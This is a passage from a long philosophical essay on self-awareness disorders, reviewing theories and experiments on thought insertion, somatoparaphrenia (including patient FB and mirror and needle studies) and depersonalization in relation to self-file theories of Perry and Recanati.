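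"Kill God" could easily be inner speech, but Langland-Hassan admits there is little direct evidence either way. Nobody has scanned people during thought insertion to see whether the brain's language areas are active, as researchers have done with people hearing voices. Clinicians don't routinely ask what language an inserted thought is in, though that would help settle the question. Some of the reports he collects also don't fit an inner speech account well. One person describes vivid images that seemed to be another person's thoughts or memories, which a fault in inner speech wouldn't explain.

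The comparator model also has to explain why people don't disown some unbidden thoughts. A defender can say that the brain issues a command even for an unwanted thought, so the thought still matches its copy. This gives the right result only because the defender has assumed a match for these thoughts and a mismatch for inserted ones. Even a real mismatch wouldn't suggest that another person was responsible, since someone who misjudges a step and stumbles doesn't usually conclude that somebody else moved her leg.

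Frith no longer defends this explanation. He concedes that the broader Bayesian approach, which now includes the comparator model, doesn't plausibly explain thought insertion either. He finds this ironic, because thought insertion was the symptom the comparator model was first meant to explain.

### A thought that nothing led up to

*Thought Insertion as a Self-Disturbance* tries to answer Frith by keeping the idea of prediction and dropping the comparison with action. It draws on predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its input and revises its predictions when they turn out wrong. How much an error matters depends on how precise the brain takes the prediction and the input to be. In the simplest case,

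new estimate = prediction + [πₛ / (πₛ + πₚ)] × (input − prediction),

where πₚ is the precision of the prediction and πₛ the precision of the input. If the prediction is four times as precise as the input, the estimate moves a fifth of the way towards the input. If the two are equally precise, it moves half the way. The difference between prediction and input hasn't changed, but it now has two and a half times as much effect.

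The prediction for a thought comes from context, especially from what the person has just been thinking. According to this proposal, these predictions are too imprecise in schizophrenia, so an ordinary thought produces a large error signal. The thought becomes abnormally salient, meaning that it stands out and seems to need an explanation. The patient explains it by supposing that someone else put it there.

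Two of the paper's co-authors interviewed a patient whose inserted thoughts were quite dull. For example, it seems to him that somebody else is in a supermarket and thinks, "I will now buy bananas". He then has this thought, although he wasn't thinking about the supermarket. He says the constant interruption disturbs him, not what the thoughts are about.

This patient is a problem for Stephens and Graham, who think that people disown thoughts that don't fit their picture of themselves, because buying bananas fits almost anyone's self-image. *Agency and Anxiety* adds that a person who has an uncharacteristic thought could conclude that she had been inconsistent. The predictive account does better because it concerns how a thought relates to the thoughts before it. It can explain an observation by Hans Gruhle, a psychiatrist who worked in Heidelberg in the early twentieth century, that inserted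 thoughts are often about harmless, everyday things, yet patients know exactly which ones they are.

In the 1920s, Gruhle's colleague Willy Mayer-Gross took mescaline in a study that gave the drug to psychiatrists and medical students to help them better understand psychosis. He concluded that people *perceive* inserted thoughts as alien, rather than *ascribing* them to an alien source, because the thoughts have become more like sensations. We should expect this on the predictive account, because the brain is treating the thought as input it didn't predict.

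I don't think salience by itself explains why the patient attributes the thought to another agent. The solution to a puzzle can come to someone suddenly, with no connection to what she was thinking, and she will usually take credit for it. A religious person might take a striking thought for a revelation, and a novelist might write it down. *Thought Insertion as a Self-Disturbance* notes that thought insertion doesn't occur in the psychoses that drugs acting on dopamine can cause in people with Parkinson's disease. Many researchers link abnormal salience to dopamine, so if salience were enough, we might expect some of these patients to report inserted thoughts.

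Mayer-Gross's observation can extend the account a little. If a thought seems to come from outside, and the patient assumes that every thought has a thinker, then somebody else must have thought it. This would also explain why some patients, like the woman with thoughts about death, are sure that a thought isn't theirs but can't say whose it is. They have concluded that it came from outside but haven't found anyone who seems likely to have thought it.

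The evidence for imprecise predictions is mixed. *From Computation to the First-Person* (Humpston, Adams and colleagues, 2019) reports that patients with schizophrenia rely too little on prior expectations in many experiments, including some with visual illusions, but too much in others. This may be because the brain makes predictions at many levels. A fault at a middle level would then weaken both the expectations that reach lower levels and the evidence that reaches higher levels, where expectations would count for relatively more. Alternatively, the illness might impair the brain's control over precision without consistently raising or lowering it. But a theory that can explain both too little and too much reliance on expectations is difficult to test.

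Humpston and colleagues also describe a model of voices that works almost the other way round. In that model, a person anxiously anticipates certain unwanted thoughts, and her anticipation gives them the qualities of things perceived. This could help explain why the patient experiences one kind of mental state rather than another, which is the question Ratcliffe and Wilkinson think we should be asking. The model fits the "Kill God" example much better than the bananas example.

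The failure that the predictive account describes is not quite a failure of any of the five components of a self-file. The closest component is the store, which keeps items together so that they can combine. The bananas thought reaches the patient's file, but nothing already there leads up to it, so the marking goes wrong.

### Something added

On both accounts so far, the inserted thought lacks something that ordinary thoughts have, either a matching copy of a command or a context that leads up to it. In *Subjective Misidentification and Thought Insertion*, Parrott (2017) argues that nothing is missing, and that the patient has ordinary first-person awareness of her thought together with a sense that this awareness is highly unusual. In *Thought Insertion and Immunity to Error of Misidentification*, he describes this sense as an overlay that alienates her from her own state of awareness.

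He compares it to the Capgras delusion, in which someone believes that an impostor has replaced a family member. On the standard explanation, a man with the delusion recognizes his wife's face but doesn't have his usual emotional response to it, so seeing her feels wrong even though she looks exactly like his wife.

Parrott thinks his view explains why patients are often ambivalent. The man in Hoerl's paper felt as though he was actually thinking the thought but still decided that it wasn't his. If ordinary awareness and a feeling of strangeness are both present, he has a reason to say both things. Theories on which the thought simply lacks a sense of agency have more trouble explaining why he felt as though he was thinking it.

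However, the contrast between missing and added is less sharp than it looks. In the Capgras delusion, the absence of an expected response produces an added feeling of strangeness. Parrott suggests that the overlay in thought insertion could be an abnormal prediction-error signal, which is nearly what *Thought Insertion as a Self-Disturbance* proposes. The remaining disagreement is about what the patient experiences. Parrott thinks she is aware of herself thinking the thought, whereas the paper holds that the thought has become more like something she perceives.

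If Parrott is right, every part of the self-file could be working normally. The introspective channel would deliver the thought as usual, and the misattribution would come from a false alarm about the channel. Perry's theory doesn't include such an alarm, but it is compatible with one.

A sense that something is highly unusual does not fully explain the belief "Chris put this in my mind". To explain the rest, Parrott relies on a delusional pattern of thinking, which brings his account close to the two-factor theories of delusions in general developed by Max Coltheart, Martin Davies and others. In these theories, the first factor prompts the delusional idea and determines what it is about. It is often a strange experience, such as the missing response in Capgras. The second factor is a fault in evaluating beliefs, which stops the person from rejecting the idea when the evidence is against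 it.

### Starting from suspicion

Langland-Hassan used to defend a two-factor account but now doubts the whole approach. He argues that if the second factor affects reasoning about everything, someone with one delusion should have many, because everybody has odd ideas that need rejecting. If it affects reasoning only about some subjects, such as the control of one's own thoughts, then it already explains what the delusion is about, and the strange experience adds nothing to the explanation.

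Coltheart and his colleagues say that the patient's ability to reject beliefs is damaged but not destroyed. The patient can still reject a passing odd idea, but not one that a strange experience repeatedly prompts. Langland-Hassan replies that, if so, a man with the Capgras delusion should recover whenever his wife leaves the room.

The second half of the dilemma seems weaker. If a woman reasons badly about where her thoughts come from, that might explain why she believes that someone inserts thoughts into her mind, but not why she thinks they inserted the thought about bananas and not the one about the garden. Something about the particular thought could still affect whether she attributes it to someone else.

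Langland-Hassan proposes that thought insertion is usually a persecutory delusion, the belief that other people intend to harm one. More than 70% of people in a first psychotic episode have such delusions. They may think that someone has tapped their phone or is following their car, and the belief that others have got into one's mind takes the same idea further. On this view, no single experience is common to all inserted thoughts, just as none underlies all delusions about the secret service.

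Langland-Hassan's evidence comes from two online forums for people with mental illness. One writer says that an evil spirit lives in his head and puts thoughts there. Another reports inserted thoughts all day about being tortured after death, and a third says the government and aliens enjoy sending frightening thoughts. Langland-Hassan found one clear exception, a person who finds the inserted thoughts comforting and has missed them since starting medication. He acknowledges that he can't verify the posts. People may also be more likely to post on a forum when they are frightened.

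Studies of which symptoms occur together provide better evidence against him. Thought insertion tends to occur with thought broadcasting and delusions of control, while persecutory delusions belong to a different group. One study found a correlation of only 0.13 between paranoid delusions and the class of "bizarre" delusions that includes thought insertion. Langland-Hassan attributes this to the rating forms, which list thought insertion and persecution separately, so a clinician who hears that aliens are inserting threats may record thought insertion but not persecution.

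He supports this with a study that assessed 411 patients four times over five years. The themes of their delusions were as likely to change as to stay the same, and patients often moved between symptoms like thought insertion and delusions of persecution. This suggests that the same people are prone to both, but it doesn't show that both delusions have the same immediate cause. Someone prone to delusions might believe that thoughts are being inserted into her mind when her thoughts feel strange, and that people are plotting against her when her thoughts feel normal.

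Part of the dispute is about what counts as thought insertion. One widely used rating scale defines it as a belief, and another as an experience that may or may not lead to a belief. Langland-Hassan defines it as the belief that someone else has inserted one's thoughts. This again leaves out people who find some of their thoughts alien but don't believe anyone inserted them. If we count these people, suspicion can't be the whole explanation, because they aren't accusing anybody. The patient with the bananas does attribute the thoughts to someone else, but he complains about the interruptions and not about being a victim.

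Still, Langland-Hassan has the most convincing answer to why the patient blames someone else. If she already believes that people are interfering with her life, she will naturally suspect them when she has a thought she can't account for. If he is right, therapy aimed at worry, which reduced persecutory delusions in a trial, should also reduce thought insertion, as perhaps should help with sleep.

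On this account, no component of the self-file has to fail. The account therefore suits a defender of Perry who wants to attribute the disorder to a fault in the patient's reasoning, which it places specifically in reasoning about other people.

### Producing the experience in healthy people

If suspicion or expectation can make a thought seem alien, it should be possible to produce a similar experience in healthy people. Hypnosis can make their own movements seem alien. *Autosuggestion* describes a study in which Sarah-Jayne Blakemore and her colleagues hypnotized healthy people and told them that a pulley would lift their arm. The participants lifted the arm themselves, without the pulley, but believed that it was moving passively.

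Eamonn Walsh and his colleagues in London tried this with thoughts. *The functional anatomy and connectivity of thought insertion and alien control* (Walsh, Oakley and colleagues, 2015), the study Patel discusses, reports that suggestion lowered people's ratings of both control over their thoughts and ownership of them. *Brain mechanisms for loss of awareness of thought and movement* (Walsh, Oakley and colleagues, 2017) describes the procedure in more detail. The experimenters hypnotized 18 highly suggestible people in a brain scanner and played them the beginnings of sentences, ten in each condition. In one condition, the participants thought of an ending and wrote it down. In another, the experimenters told them that an engineer had composed the ending, inserted it into their minds and then moved their hand to write it. A third condition added that the engineer was preventing them from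 being aware of the thoughts and movements.

After each condition, the participants rated their control, ownership and awareness from 0 to 10. All three ratings differed clearly between conditions, for both thoughts and movements. The suggestion about the engineer lowered awareness by 1.4 points even when nobody had mentioned awareness. The further suggestion lowered awareness much more, but its additional effect on ownership fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). So suggestion seems able to interfere with the channel as well as the marking.

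The participants might only have been saying what the experimenters wanted to hear. But Eckstein, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2025) report in *Increased feelings of external influence during instructed imaginations* that Walsh's team also asked people to pretend that the engineer was influencing them, and that pretending didn't significantly change their ratings. This makes deliberate play-acting less likely, though it doesn't rule out Patel's view that people can simulate having a thought without knowing that they are doing so.

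Jay Olson and his colleagues used deception instead of hypnosis. With stage magic and a scientific-sounding story, they convinced volunteers that a fake brain scanner could read their minds and influence them. The volunteers chose numbers both when they thought the machine was reading their minds and when they thought it was influencing them. In the second case, they felt less control over their choices and took longer to make them, and a second experiment gave the same result. Boing Boing's *Scientist uses magic (and psychology) to implant thoughts and read minds* (2016) quotes volunteers who felt "some kind of force" or felt their brain getting "stuck" on a number. One described a voice dragging them away from the number they already had in mind. The volunteers had made these choices themselves but did not feel in control of them.

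Klock, Voss and colleagues (2021) carried out the most elaborate of these deceptions in *The thought from the machine*. They told students that a magnetic stimulator in the scanner could make them think of an animal. The "stimulator" was an ordinary part of the scanner, but a supposed expert showed the students a video of real magnetic stimulation making someone's hand move. On each of 80 trials, the participants waited ten seconds for an animal to come to mind, then rated how sure they were that they had generated the thought themselves. A coloured light showed that the machine was on in 20 trials and off in another 20. In the other 40, the light didn't show whether the machine was on, and the participants had to judge for themselves.

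The researchers analysed data from 29 participants, who judged that the machine was on in 44.1% of the uncertain trials. Participants felt less like the author of the thought when the light indicated that the machine was on than when it indicated that it was off. They felt even less like the author in the uncertain trials when they judged that it was on. Something about certain thoughts may have seemed foreign to them. But each participant gave the low rating and the judgement about the machine within seconds of each other, so either could have produced the other. People who lost more of their sense of authorship also tended to lose more of their sense of control (r = 0.75), so it is hard to say which the deception changed.

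I think Klock and colleagues overstate this when they describe it as an experience that usually only patients with schizophrenia report. The scale ran from "Me" to the machine and asked what had generated the thought. A student could answer "the machine" and still regard the thought of a zebra as her own, just as a patient with controlled thoughts may say that they are hers. Nor was the machine supposed to be having the thought itself. Walsh's engineer is closer to Eamonn Andrews, because he is a person who composes the sentence first. But a participant who gives a low number for "ownership" might mean only that the engineer wrote the sentence.

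These experiments lowered participants' sense of authorship over their thoughts and their ratings of ownership, so it would be wrong to claim that no technique can manipulate either. But the experiments do not show that a healthy person has sincerely said that someone else was thinking a thought in her mind.

These experiments also reverse the order of events in two-factor theories. Participants first came to believe that something was influencing them, and then their thoughts felt less like their own. This is what we would expect if Langland-Hassan is right that the belief matters more than any special experience. But an experimenter gave the participants the belief, along with a machine or an engineer to blame, whereas patients arrive at it on their own.

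Eckstein and colleagues tried a similar deception on patients. They asked 16 people with schizophrenia, 5 with schizoaffective disorder and 22 healthy people to imagine things such as a balloon for ten seconds at a time. During each trial, participants wore a device that passed a very weak current through the head, touched hands with the experimenter, or did neither. The researchers told them whether anyone was trying to influence what they imagined. Patients rated the outside influence at 3.41 on average on a scale from 1 to 9, and healthy people rated it at 2.13. When the researchers told them only that half the trials would include an attempt, neither group did better than chance at guessing which ones.

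Being told that someone was trying to influence them raised healthy people's ratings by 0.58 points but patients' by only 0.21, which could easily be chance. The device or the hand raised patients' ratings by 1.24 points even when the experimenter had said that nobody was trying to influence them, compared with 0.36 for healthy people. Eckstein and colleagues suggest that the patients may not have trusted the experimenter, which would fit Langland-Hassan's account. But they also consider that patients may find it harder to revise a first impression.

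The study was small, all the patients were taking medication, and the researchers hadn't selected them for thought insertion. They also asked how much something had influenced an image, but didn't ask whose image it was. A patient who gave a high rating could still be quite sure that she was the one imagining the balloon.

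## Somatoparaphrenia: feeling touch in a hand one disowns

A patient with somatoparaphrenia disowns a hand or an arm that anyone can see is attached to her, whereas a patient with thought insertion disowns a thought that only she can observe. Doctors can touch the disowned limb while the patient's eyes are closed, show it to her in a mirror or bring a needle towards it, so the evidence depends less on how patients describe what they feel.

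The disorder usually follows a stroke in the right hemisphere and affects the left arm, which is often paralysed and numb. The neurologists Bernhard Baier and Hans-Otto Karnath examined 79 consecutive patients with acute right-hemisphere strokes. According to *Self-Consciousness and Immunity*, 11 of them felt estranged from a limb. Five said only that it wasn't theirs. The other six thought it belonged to someone else: two named their wives, three the doctor examining them, and one a patient in the same room.

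Some researchers use "somatoparaphrenia" only for cases like those six and call the other five "asomatognosia". *Limb Misidentification* instead uses "asomatognosia" as the general term for ignoring, forgetting, misperceiving or denying parts of one's body. It also notes that these disorders are often short-lived, so researchers who test patients late may classify someone who disowned her arm a week earlier as unaffected. Some patients who recover still describe whose arm it was during the episode as a plain fact.

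### Neglect, denied paralysis and strangeness

Most people who disown an arm also have other disorders that are easy to confuse with the disownership. In personal neglect, a person pays too little attention to one side of her body and may comb only the right half of her hair. She need not have any particular belief about whose arm her left arm is. In anosognosia for hemiplegia, a person denies that she is paralysed and may insist that she has just moved her left arm, which she still regards as hers.

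*What is Mine?* (Invernizzi, Gandola and colleagues, 2013) describes five patients who knew that the affected arm was paralysed but said that it wasn't theirs. Somatoparaphrenia without denial of paralysis is rare. *Visual Neuropsychology in Development* cites the same paper for the claim that somatoparaphrenia can also occur without neglect, but all five patients had at least mild neglect, so these cases don't support the claim.

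A limb can also feel strange to someone who knows that it is hers. Gennaro (2021), in *Inserted Thoughts and the Higher-Order Thought Theory of Consciousness*, illustrates somatoparaphrenia with the remark that "parts of my body feel as if they didn't belong to me". The "as if" makes this a poor example, because someone with the delusion would say that the arm does belong to someone else, such as her niece. But the boundary between the feeling and the delusion is not always sharp. *Human self and Neurosurgery*, a 2025 review, reports that some patients who deny any disturbance in an interview show a mild one when asked to mark their sense of ownership on a line.

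### Where the damage is

Researchers have linked the disorder to damage in many brain areas, including the posterior insula, the supramarginal gyrus and the orbitofrontal cortex. Because most patients also have neglect and paralysis, the damage seen on their scans may cause those problems rather than the delusion.

In *An anatomical account of somatoparaphrenia*, Gandola, Invernizzi and colleagues (2012) compared 11 patients who had the delusion with 11 who didn't but whose neglect, paralysis and denial of paralysis were equally severe. The patients with the delusion had more damage deep in the brain, in the white matter and in the thalamus, basal ganglia and amygdala. In *Motor Versus Body Awareness*, Moro, Pernigo and Tsakiris also found that the damage associated with disownership was nearer the middle of the brain than the damage associated with denial of paralysis. The 2025 review attributes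 disorders of bodily awareness to widespread networks, not to one region.

Gandola and colleagues propose that the deep damage stops most information about the arm from reaching the cortex, and that damage within the temporal lobe makes the arm seem less familiar. In self-file terms, the deep damage would break a channel, while the temporal damage would cause something closer to a fault in marking. The second part of the proposal resembles the usual explanation of the Capgras delusion, which also involves a missing response to something familiar.

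Some patients with somatoparaphrenia disown a hand in which they can feel touch. A defender of Perry could most easily explain the disorder if patients had lost feeling in the hand, since he can already explain how someone fails to recognize her own arm by sight.

### FB and her niece's hand

*Feeling touches in someone else's hand* (Bottini, Bisiach and colleagues, 2002) describes the best known of these patients, FB, a woman who had had a stroke in her right hemisphere. Her left side was paralysed, and in routine examinations she reported no touch on her left hand. She said that the hand belonged to her niece. She knew where she was and the date, and showed no other sign of mental deterioration. The stroke had damaged the basal ganglia and the white matter beneath the insula but had spared the primary somatosensory cortex, which the brain needs to process touch.

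The examiners blindfolded FB. Before each trial, they told her that they were about to touch her right hand, her left hand or her niece's hand. Whether they said "your left hand" or "your niece's hand", they touched the back of her left hand. She felt nothing when they had said "your left hand", but reported the touch when they had said "your niece's hand".

The examiners ran four sessions over two days. Each session included nine catch trials, three for each of the three warnings, in which they gave the warning but touched nothing. FB reported no touch in any of the 36 catch trials.

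This makes it unlikely that she said yes whenever she heard the word "niece". It isn't quite conclusive, because only 12 of the catch trials mentioned the niece, and someone who wrongly said yes a tenth of the time would have about a 28% chance of getting all 12 right. But such a person would rarely have reported the real touches.

The catch trials are less helpful for the other condition. When the examiners said that they would touch FB's own left hand, she may have felt a touch on what she took to be her niece's hand and answered no because she believed nobody had touched her own. *Have I Been Touched?*, a review of research on the awareness of touch, says that the examiners asked her both whether and where she felt a touch. She could therefore have mentioned her niece's hand, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

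Bottini and colleagues suggest that FB's belief about the hand conflicted with her ability to feel touch on it, and that mentioning the niece temporarily removed the conflict. They think her numbness and delusion may both result from damage to her body image, meaning her conscious representation of her own body.

FB's case poses two problems for the self-file theories. On Perry's account, she should automatically file the touch as her own, and she seems to accept that she feels it. But she files the hand under her niece, so she doesn't reach the ordinary conclusion that someone has touched *her* hand. On Recanati's account, the failure could lie in the step he calls reflection.

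The other problem is that both philosophers describe information travelling from the channels into the file. In FB's case, her existing beliefs about the hand and what the examiners told her seem to have determined whether she became aware of the touch at all. This is compatible with both theories, but neither gives a reason to expect it.

Moro, Zampini and Aglioti, in *Changes in spatial position of hands modify tactile extinction but not disownership*, restored feeling without mentioning anyone else. They tested two patients who disowned their left hands and missed touches on them. When the researchers moved the left hand to the right side of the body, the patients could feel touch on it but still said it wasn't theirs. When the researchers moved the healthy right hand to the left side, the patients missed some touches on it too.

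These two patients are better evidence than FB that feeling touch in a hand isn't enough to make someone accept the hand as her own, because nobody had suggested to them that the touch was on another person's hand. When their hands were on the right, they could feel touch in them and the delusion remained, so the delusion can't just be a patient's explanation for an arm she can't feel at that moment.

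### The arm in the mirror

A patient can also learn about her arm by seeing it, and the angle from which she sees it matters. Fotopoulou, Jenkinson and colleagues (2011), in *Mirror-view reverses somatoparaphrenia*, tested five people with right-hemisphere damage, neglect and a paralysed left side, two of whom had somatoparaphrenia. The researchers asked whose the left hand was, alternating between a direct view of the arms and a view in a mirror placed in front of the patient.

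When the two patients looked directly at the hand, they consistently said it was someone else's. They accepted it as their own significantly more often when they saw it in the mirror. They could change their answer within a few seconds when the view changed, and they didn't find this particularly remarkable. Whether the experimenter touched the hand at the same time made no difference.

Their mistake is almost the reverse of the one Ernst Mach made on the bus, because they recognized themselves in the mirror but failed to recognize the hand at the end of their own arm. Fotopoulou and colleagues take this to show that the patient's body as she feels it is no longer connected to her body as an outside observer would see it.

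A later paper from the same line of research, *Body ownership and attention in the mirror*, considers whether attention explains the effect. A mirror shows the patient her arm from a different angle, but it also makes the arm appear further away, and these patients have particular trouble attending to things near them on the left. The paper concludes that both the outside view and the direction of attention contribute. The mirror did not help the patient in *Modulation of somatoparaphrenia following left hemisphere damage* (2012), one of the rare cases with left-hemisphere damage, but seeing and feeling a touch together did. With only two patients in one study and one in the other, it is hard to say which result is more typical.

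The patients' responses after the mirror trials matter most for the self-file. Perry's fuller self-notion is meant to keep what a person learns from a mirror. These patients learned that the hand was theirs but could not use this a few seconds later, when they looked at the same hand directly. Either the information entered the file but didn't stay, or it stayed but didn't influence what they thought when they looked down. In both cases, the file didn't work as it should for that hand. The patients also didn't notice that they were contradicting themselves, though people normally notice when two items in one file conflict.

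### A needle coming towards the hand

Most people sweat slightly when they see a needle approaching their skin. This makes the skin conduct electricity better, and researchers can measure the change before the needle arrives. Romano, Gandola and colleagues (2014) used this measure in *Arousal responses to noxious stimuli in somatoparaphrenia and anosognosia* to study how people respond to threats to a hand they disown.

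The five patients with somatoparaphrenia responded normally when the needle approached the right hand, but much more weakly or not at all when it approached the left. Patients who had lost feeling in a hand but still regarded it as theirs responded normally, so numbness doesn't explain the difference. Romano and colleagues conclude that the disowned hand has become deeply detached from the patient's representation of her body.

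The experiment shows that the disorder affects more than what patients say, but not how they would act. Sweating is a sign of alarm but doesn't protect the hand, and a paralysed hand can't pull away from a needle. A more informative test would be whether a patient reaches across with her good hand to shield the other one. On Perry's account, if the hand is missing from the self-notion that motivates her to protect herself, she should have no more reason to shield it than to shield a stranger's.

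### Taking an examiner's hand for one's own

Francesca Garbarini and her colleagues in Italy have studied patients who make the opposite mistake. The patient, who usually also has right-hemisphere damage, sits with both hands on a table. An examiner stands behind her and puts his left arm on the table, between her left arm and her body. She immediately takes the examiner's hand to be hers.

Healthy people can come to feel that a rubber hand is theirs if they watch someone stroke it while feeling the same strokes on their own hidden hand, though they know it isn't really theirs. The patients are convinced, without any stroking, that someone else's hand is theirs, but only if it is a real hand in a position where their own left hand could be. A right hand next to their healthy right hand has no such effect. *Bimanual coupling paradigm as an effective tool to investigate productive behaviors*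 reports that patients treat and care for the examiner's arm as if it were their own.

The patients normally accept their left hand as their own. They deny that it is theirs only when the examiner's hand is present, perhaps because they know that nobody has two left hands. *Feeling touch on the own hand restores the capacity to visually discriminate* (2017) reports that a patient who feels a touch on her own hand can again tell it apart from the examiner's. Touch corrects the mistake about ownership, which it did not do for Moro, Zampini and Aglioti's two patients.

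In one experiment, researchers pricked the patients' and the examiner's hands with a pin and asked the patients to rate what they felt from 0 (nothing) to 5. The patients had fairly good feeling in both of their own hands. They rated pricks to the examiner's left hand as high as pricks to their own right hand, but felt nothing when the examiner's right hand was pricked. Their skin conductance also rose as much when the pin approached the examiner's left hand as when it approached their own right hand.

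Other researchers measured a response closer to a protective action. A stimulus to the hand can make a person blink, and the blink is stronger when the hand is close to the face. *Bodily ownership modulation in defensive responses* reports that patients blinked more strongly when the examiner's hand was near their face, even though their own hand, which received the stimulus, was far away. The brainstem controls this reflex without any decision by the patient. Only one patient was tested for comparison, who had similar paralysis and loss of feeling but no mistaken ownership, and that patient didn't have the stronger blink.

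These patients resemble Ben, who feels full when Ann eats, but Ben is actually connected to Ann's stomach. The patients only see the examiner's hand, and they feel touch in it apparently because they take it to be theirs.

Most surprisingly, when no other hand was on the table, patients said that their left hand was theirs and felt the pin in it, yet their skin conductance didn't rise as the pin approached. The researchers think that the patients have already partly disowned the hand without knowing it, and that this makes them ready to accept another hand as their own. These patients have damage in deep white matter that is also damaged in somatoparaphrenia, which fits the idea that the two disorders have similar causes.

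### Is there a feeling of ownership to lose?

One explanation of somatoparaphrenia is that people with the condition have lost a feeling of mineness that everyone else has about their limbs. Philosophers disagree about whether this feeling exists. Frédérique de Vignemont defends the existence of a sense of bodily ownership in *Body Meets Self*, an interview that also discusses arguments from "phenomenal contrast", which rely on two experiences that differ only in whether the supposed feeling is present. José Luis Bermúdez thinks that no separate feeling is needed. On his account, as Gennaro describes it, the sense of ownership consists only of feeling sensations at places in a body and tending to judge that the body is one's own.

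Moro, Zampini and Aglioti's patients seem to provide the contrast de Vignemont needs, since they could feel a touch in the left hand without accepting the hand as their own. Bermúdez could answer that they still tend to judge the hand to be theirs and that the delusion overrides this tendency. That is possible, but the delusion would still need explaining. The contrast is also imperfect, because a patient with a paralysed arm and neglect differs from a healthy person in many ways besides ownership.

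Gennaro has a more general objection to arguments of this kind. Being unable to breathe changes a person's experience dramatically, but it doesn't follow that she normally feels herself breathing. Similarly, damage to her representation of an arm might make the arm feel alien, even if she never had a positive feeling that it was hers.

Another case suggests that people sometimes have a positive feeling of ownership. *Feeling without localizing* describes a 42-year-old man with left-hemisphere damage whose young son was sitting on his lap. When the boy reached for a toy, the man felt that his son's right arm was his own, and found this very uncomfortable. He could describe the feeling as strange, unlike the patients who were convinced that the examiner's hand was theirs. His discomfort is hard to explain with a theory that allows only for judgements, though it doesn't follow that people constantly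 have the same feeling about their own arms.

### Could it be only a false belief?

A defender of the self-file can reply that somatoparaphrenia is a mistake about a limb, like a mistake about who owns a coat, rather than a disorder of self-representation. Gennaro points out that many patients feel nothing in the limb, so they have no sensation to disown. He suggests that a patient who does feel something has two conscious states, a sensation in the hand and a belief that the hand belongs to someone else.

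The philosopher David Rosenthal compares FB to people who feel pain in a limb they have lost. They are wrong about where the pain is, but they have no doubt that it is theirs. FB likewise feels her own sensation and places it in her niece's hand. Lane and Liang (2010), in *Mental ownership and higher-order thought*, reply that he assumes what FB would say about whose sensation it was. They think a clinician should have asked her, "Are you sure it is you who is feeling your niece's sensation?" No answer from her is on record, so the simpler reading is that she attributes only the hand to her niece, though Lane and Liang use the case to argue for a stronger claim.

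So the reply is probably right about "I". Nothing suggests that FB means anyone else by the word, or that she thinks her niece is answering the examiner. A false belief could also explain some of the other results. Someone who thinks a hand belongs to her doctor may be less alarmed when a needle approaches it.

But unlike a mistake about a coat, the delusion can disappear when the patient sees her hand in a mirror and return when she looks down. *Multiple Dissociations in Patients With Disorders of Body Awareness* (Bottini, Magnani and colleagues, 2018) lists cold water in the ear, which stimulates the organs of balance, among the treatments that can change disturbances of awareness after brain damage. People don't usually correct their beliefs because of cold water in the ear. If the delusion is a belief, something other than evidence sustains it, most likely a damaged representation of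 the body.

Whether that counts as damage to the self-file depends on what the file includes. An arm that the patient neither accepts as hers nor prepares to defend seems to be missing from Recanati's proto-file, the part that guides action. Her explicit SELF file could otherwise still work normally. Perry would have to say something similar about the primitive self-notion, and could no longer attribute the whole disorder to bad reasoning.

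Bodily responses can also fail to match beliefs in people who haven't had a stroke. Some people with no apparent brain injury want a surgeon to amputate a healthy limb because it doesn't fit their idea of their body. Romano, Sedda and Bottini (2015), in *Body ownership*, measured skin conductance in ten of them. When a needle approached the unwanted limb without touching it, the response was weaker than normal, as it is in somatoparaphrenia. When the needle touched the limb, the response was stronger than on the other side. Romano and colleagues suggest that these people pay so little attention to the limb that they don't anticipate the touch and are startled by it. They don't believe that the limb belongs to someone else, so such a belief can't explain their weaker response to the approaching needle.

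## Depersonalization: knowing that a state is one's own without feeling it

A patient with depersonalization can look at a hand that doesn't feel like hers and still know that it is hers, whereas a woman with somatoparaphrenia may insist that her left hand belongs to her niece. Billon, in *Basic Self-Awareness*, quotes a patient with depersonalization who says it almost feels as if she had died and "no one has thought to tell me". She sometimes watches her hand writing and feels that she isn't telling it to.

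Other patients in Billon's paper say that their thoughts seem to come from somewhere else, although they are thinking nothing unusual, or that a pain feels like someone else's. One patient sometimes had to go into a shop and ask for something, just to get new proof of being himself. Chronic depersonalization affects 1 to 2% of people and typically begins between the ages of 16 and 23, according to *Abnormal cardiovascular sympathetic and parasympathetic responses to physical and emotional stimuli*. The paper also lists pain, thirst and hunger among the feelings that depersonalization can dull.

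Doctors diagnose the disorder only if the patient realizes that these impressions are misleading. She therefore attributes ownership much as anyone else does. She says that the hand and the thoughts are hers but don't feel like hers. In the 1890s, the French psychologist Pierre Janet described a boy who, when someone pricked him, said that he felt it and that they had hurt him. The boy then took this back and explained that he hadn't really felt it himself, and that it was "as if you hurt someone else".

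Thought insertion affects only some of a patient's thoughts, whereas in severe depersonalization everything a person perceives, intends or feels can seem foreign. A missing sense of agency can't explain all of this, because people don't normally feel that they produce their own pains.

### What the questionnaire measures

Researchers usually measure the disorder with the Cambridge Depersonalization Scale, on which people rate how often they have had each of 29 experiences in the past six months, and for how long. *The Cambridge Depersonalization Scale* (2000) reports a trial of it on 35 patients with depersonalization disorder, 22 with anxiety disorders and 20 with epilepsy. One item reads "Parts of my body feel as if they didn't belong to me", a remark Gennaro uses to illustrate somatoparaphrenia. *Striking Discrepancy of Anomalous Body Experiences with Normal Interoceptive Accuracy* (Michal,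 Reuchlein and colleagues, 2014) lists nine items about the body. Five contain "as if", and all nine contain "I" or "my", so patients report their detachment from themselves by agreeing with first-person sentences.

Factor analysis identifies groups of items on which the same people tend to score high. In *Unpacking the depersonalization syndrome*, Sierra, Baker and colleagues found four groups in the answers of 138 patients: anomalous body experience, emotional numbing, anomalous subjective recall and alienation from surroundings. Together these accounted for 73.3% of the variation in scores. *De-constructing depersonalization* (2008) reports five groups in 394 patients, including unreality of the self. The groupings may not hold for everyone. *Factor Structure of the Cambridge Depersonalization Scale in Trauma-Exposed College Students* (2013) reports that earlier groupings didn't fit the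 answers of 534 students, though the researchers had chosen these students for their exposure to trauma, not because they had the disorder.

Both studies of patients found separate groups for emotional numbing and for the feeling that the surroundings are unreal. *Emotional Experience and Awareness of Self* also reports that patients without any numbing are very rare. If the street outside can seem as unreal to a patient as her own hand, the feeling she has lost may not be specifically about herself.

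### When patients drop the "as if"

People with the Cotard delusion say that they are dead or that they don't exist. Billon treats it as the delusional form of depersonalization, because patients with the two conditions describe similar experiences, such as feeling as if they didn't exist, and differ mainly in whether they believe that they really don't exist.

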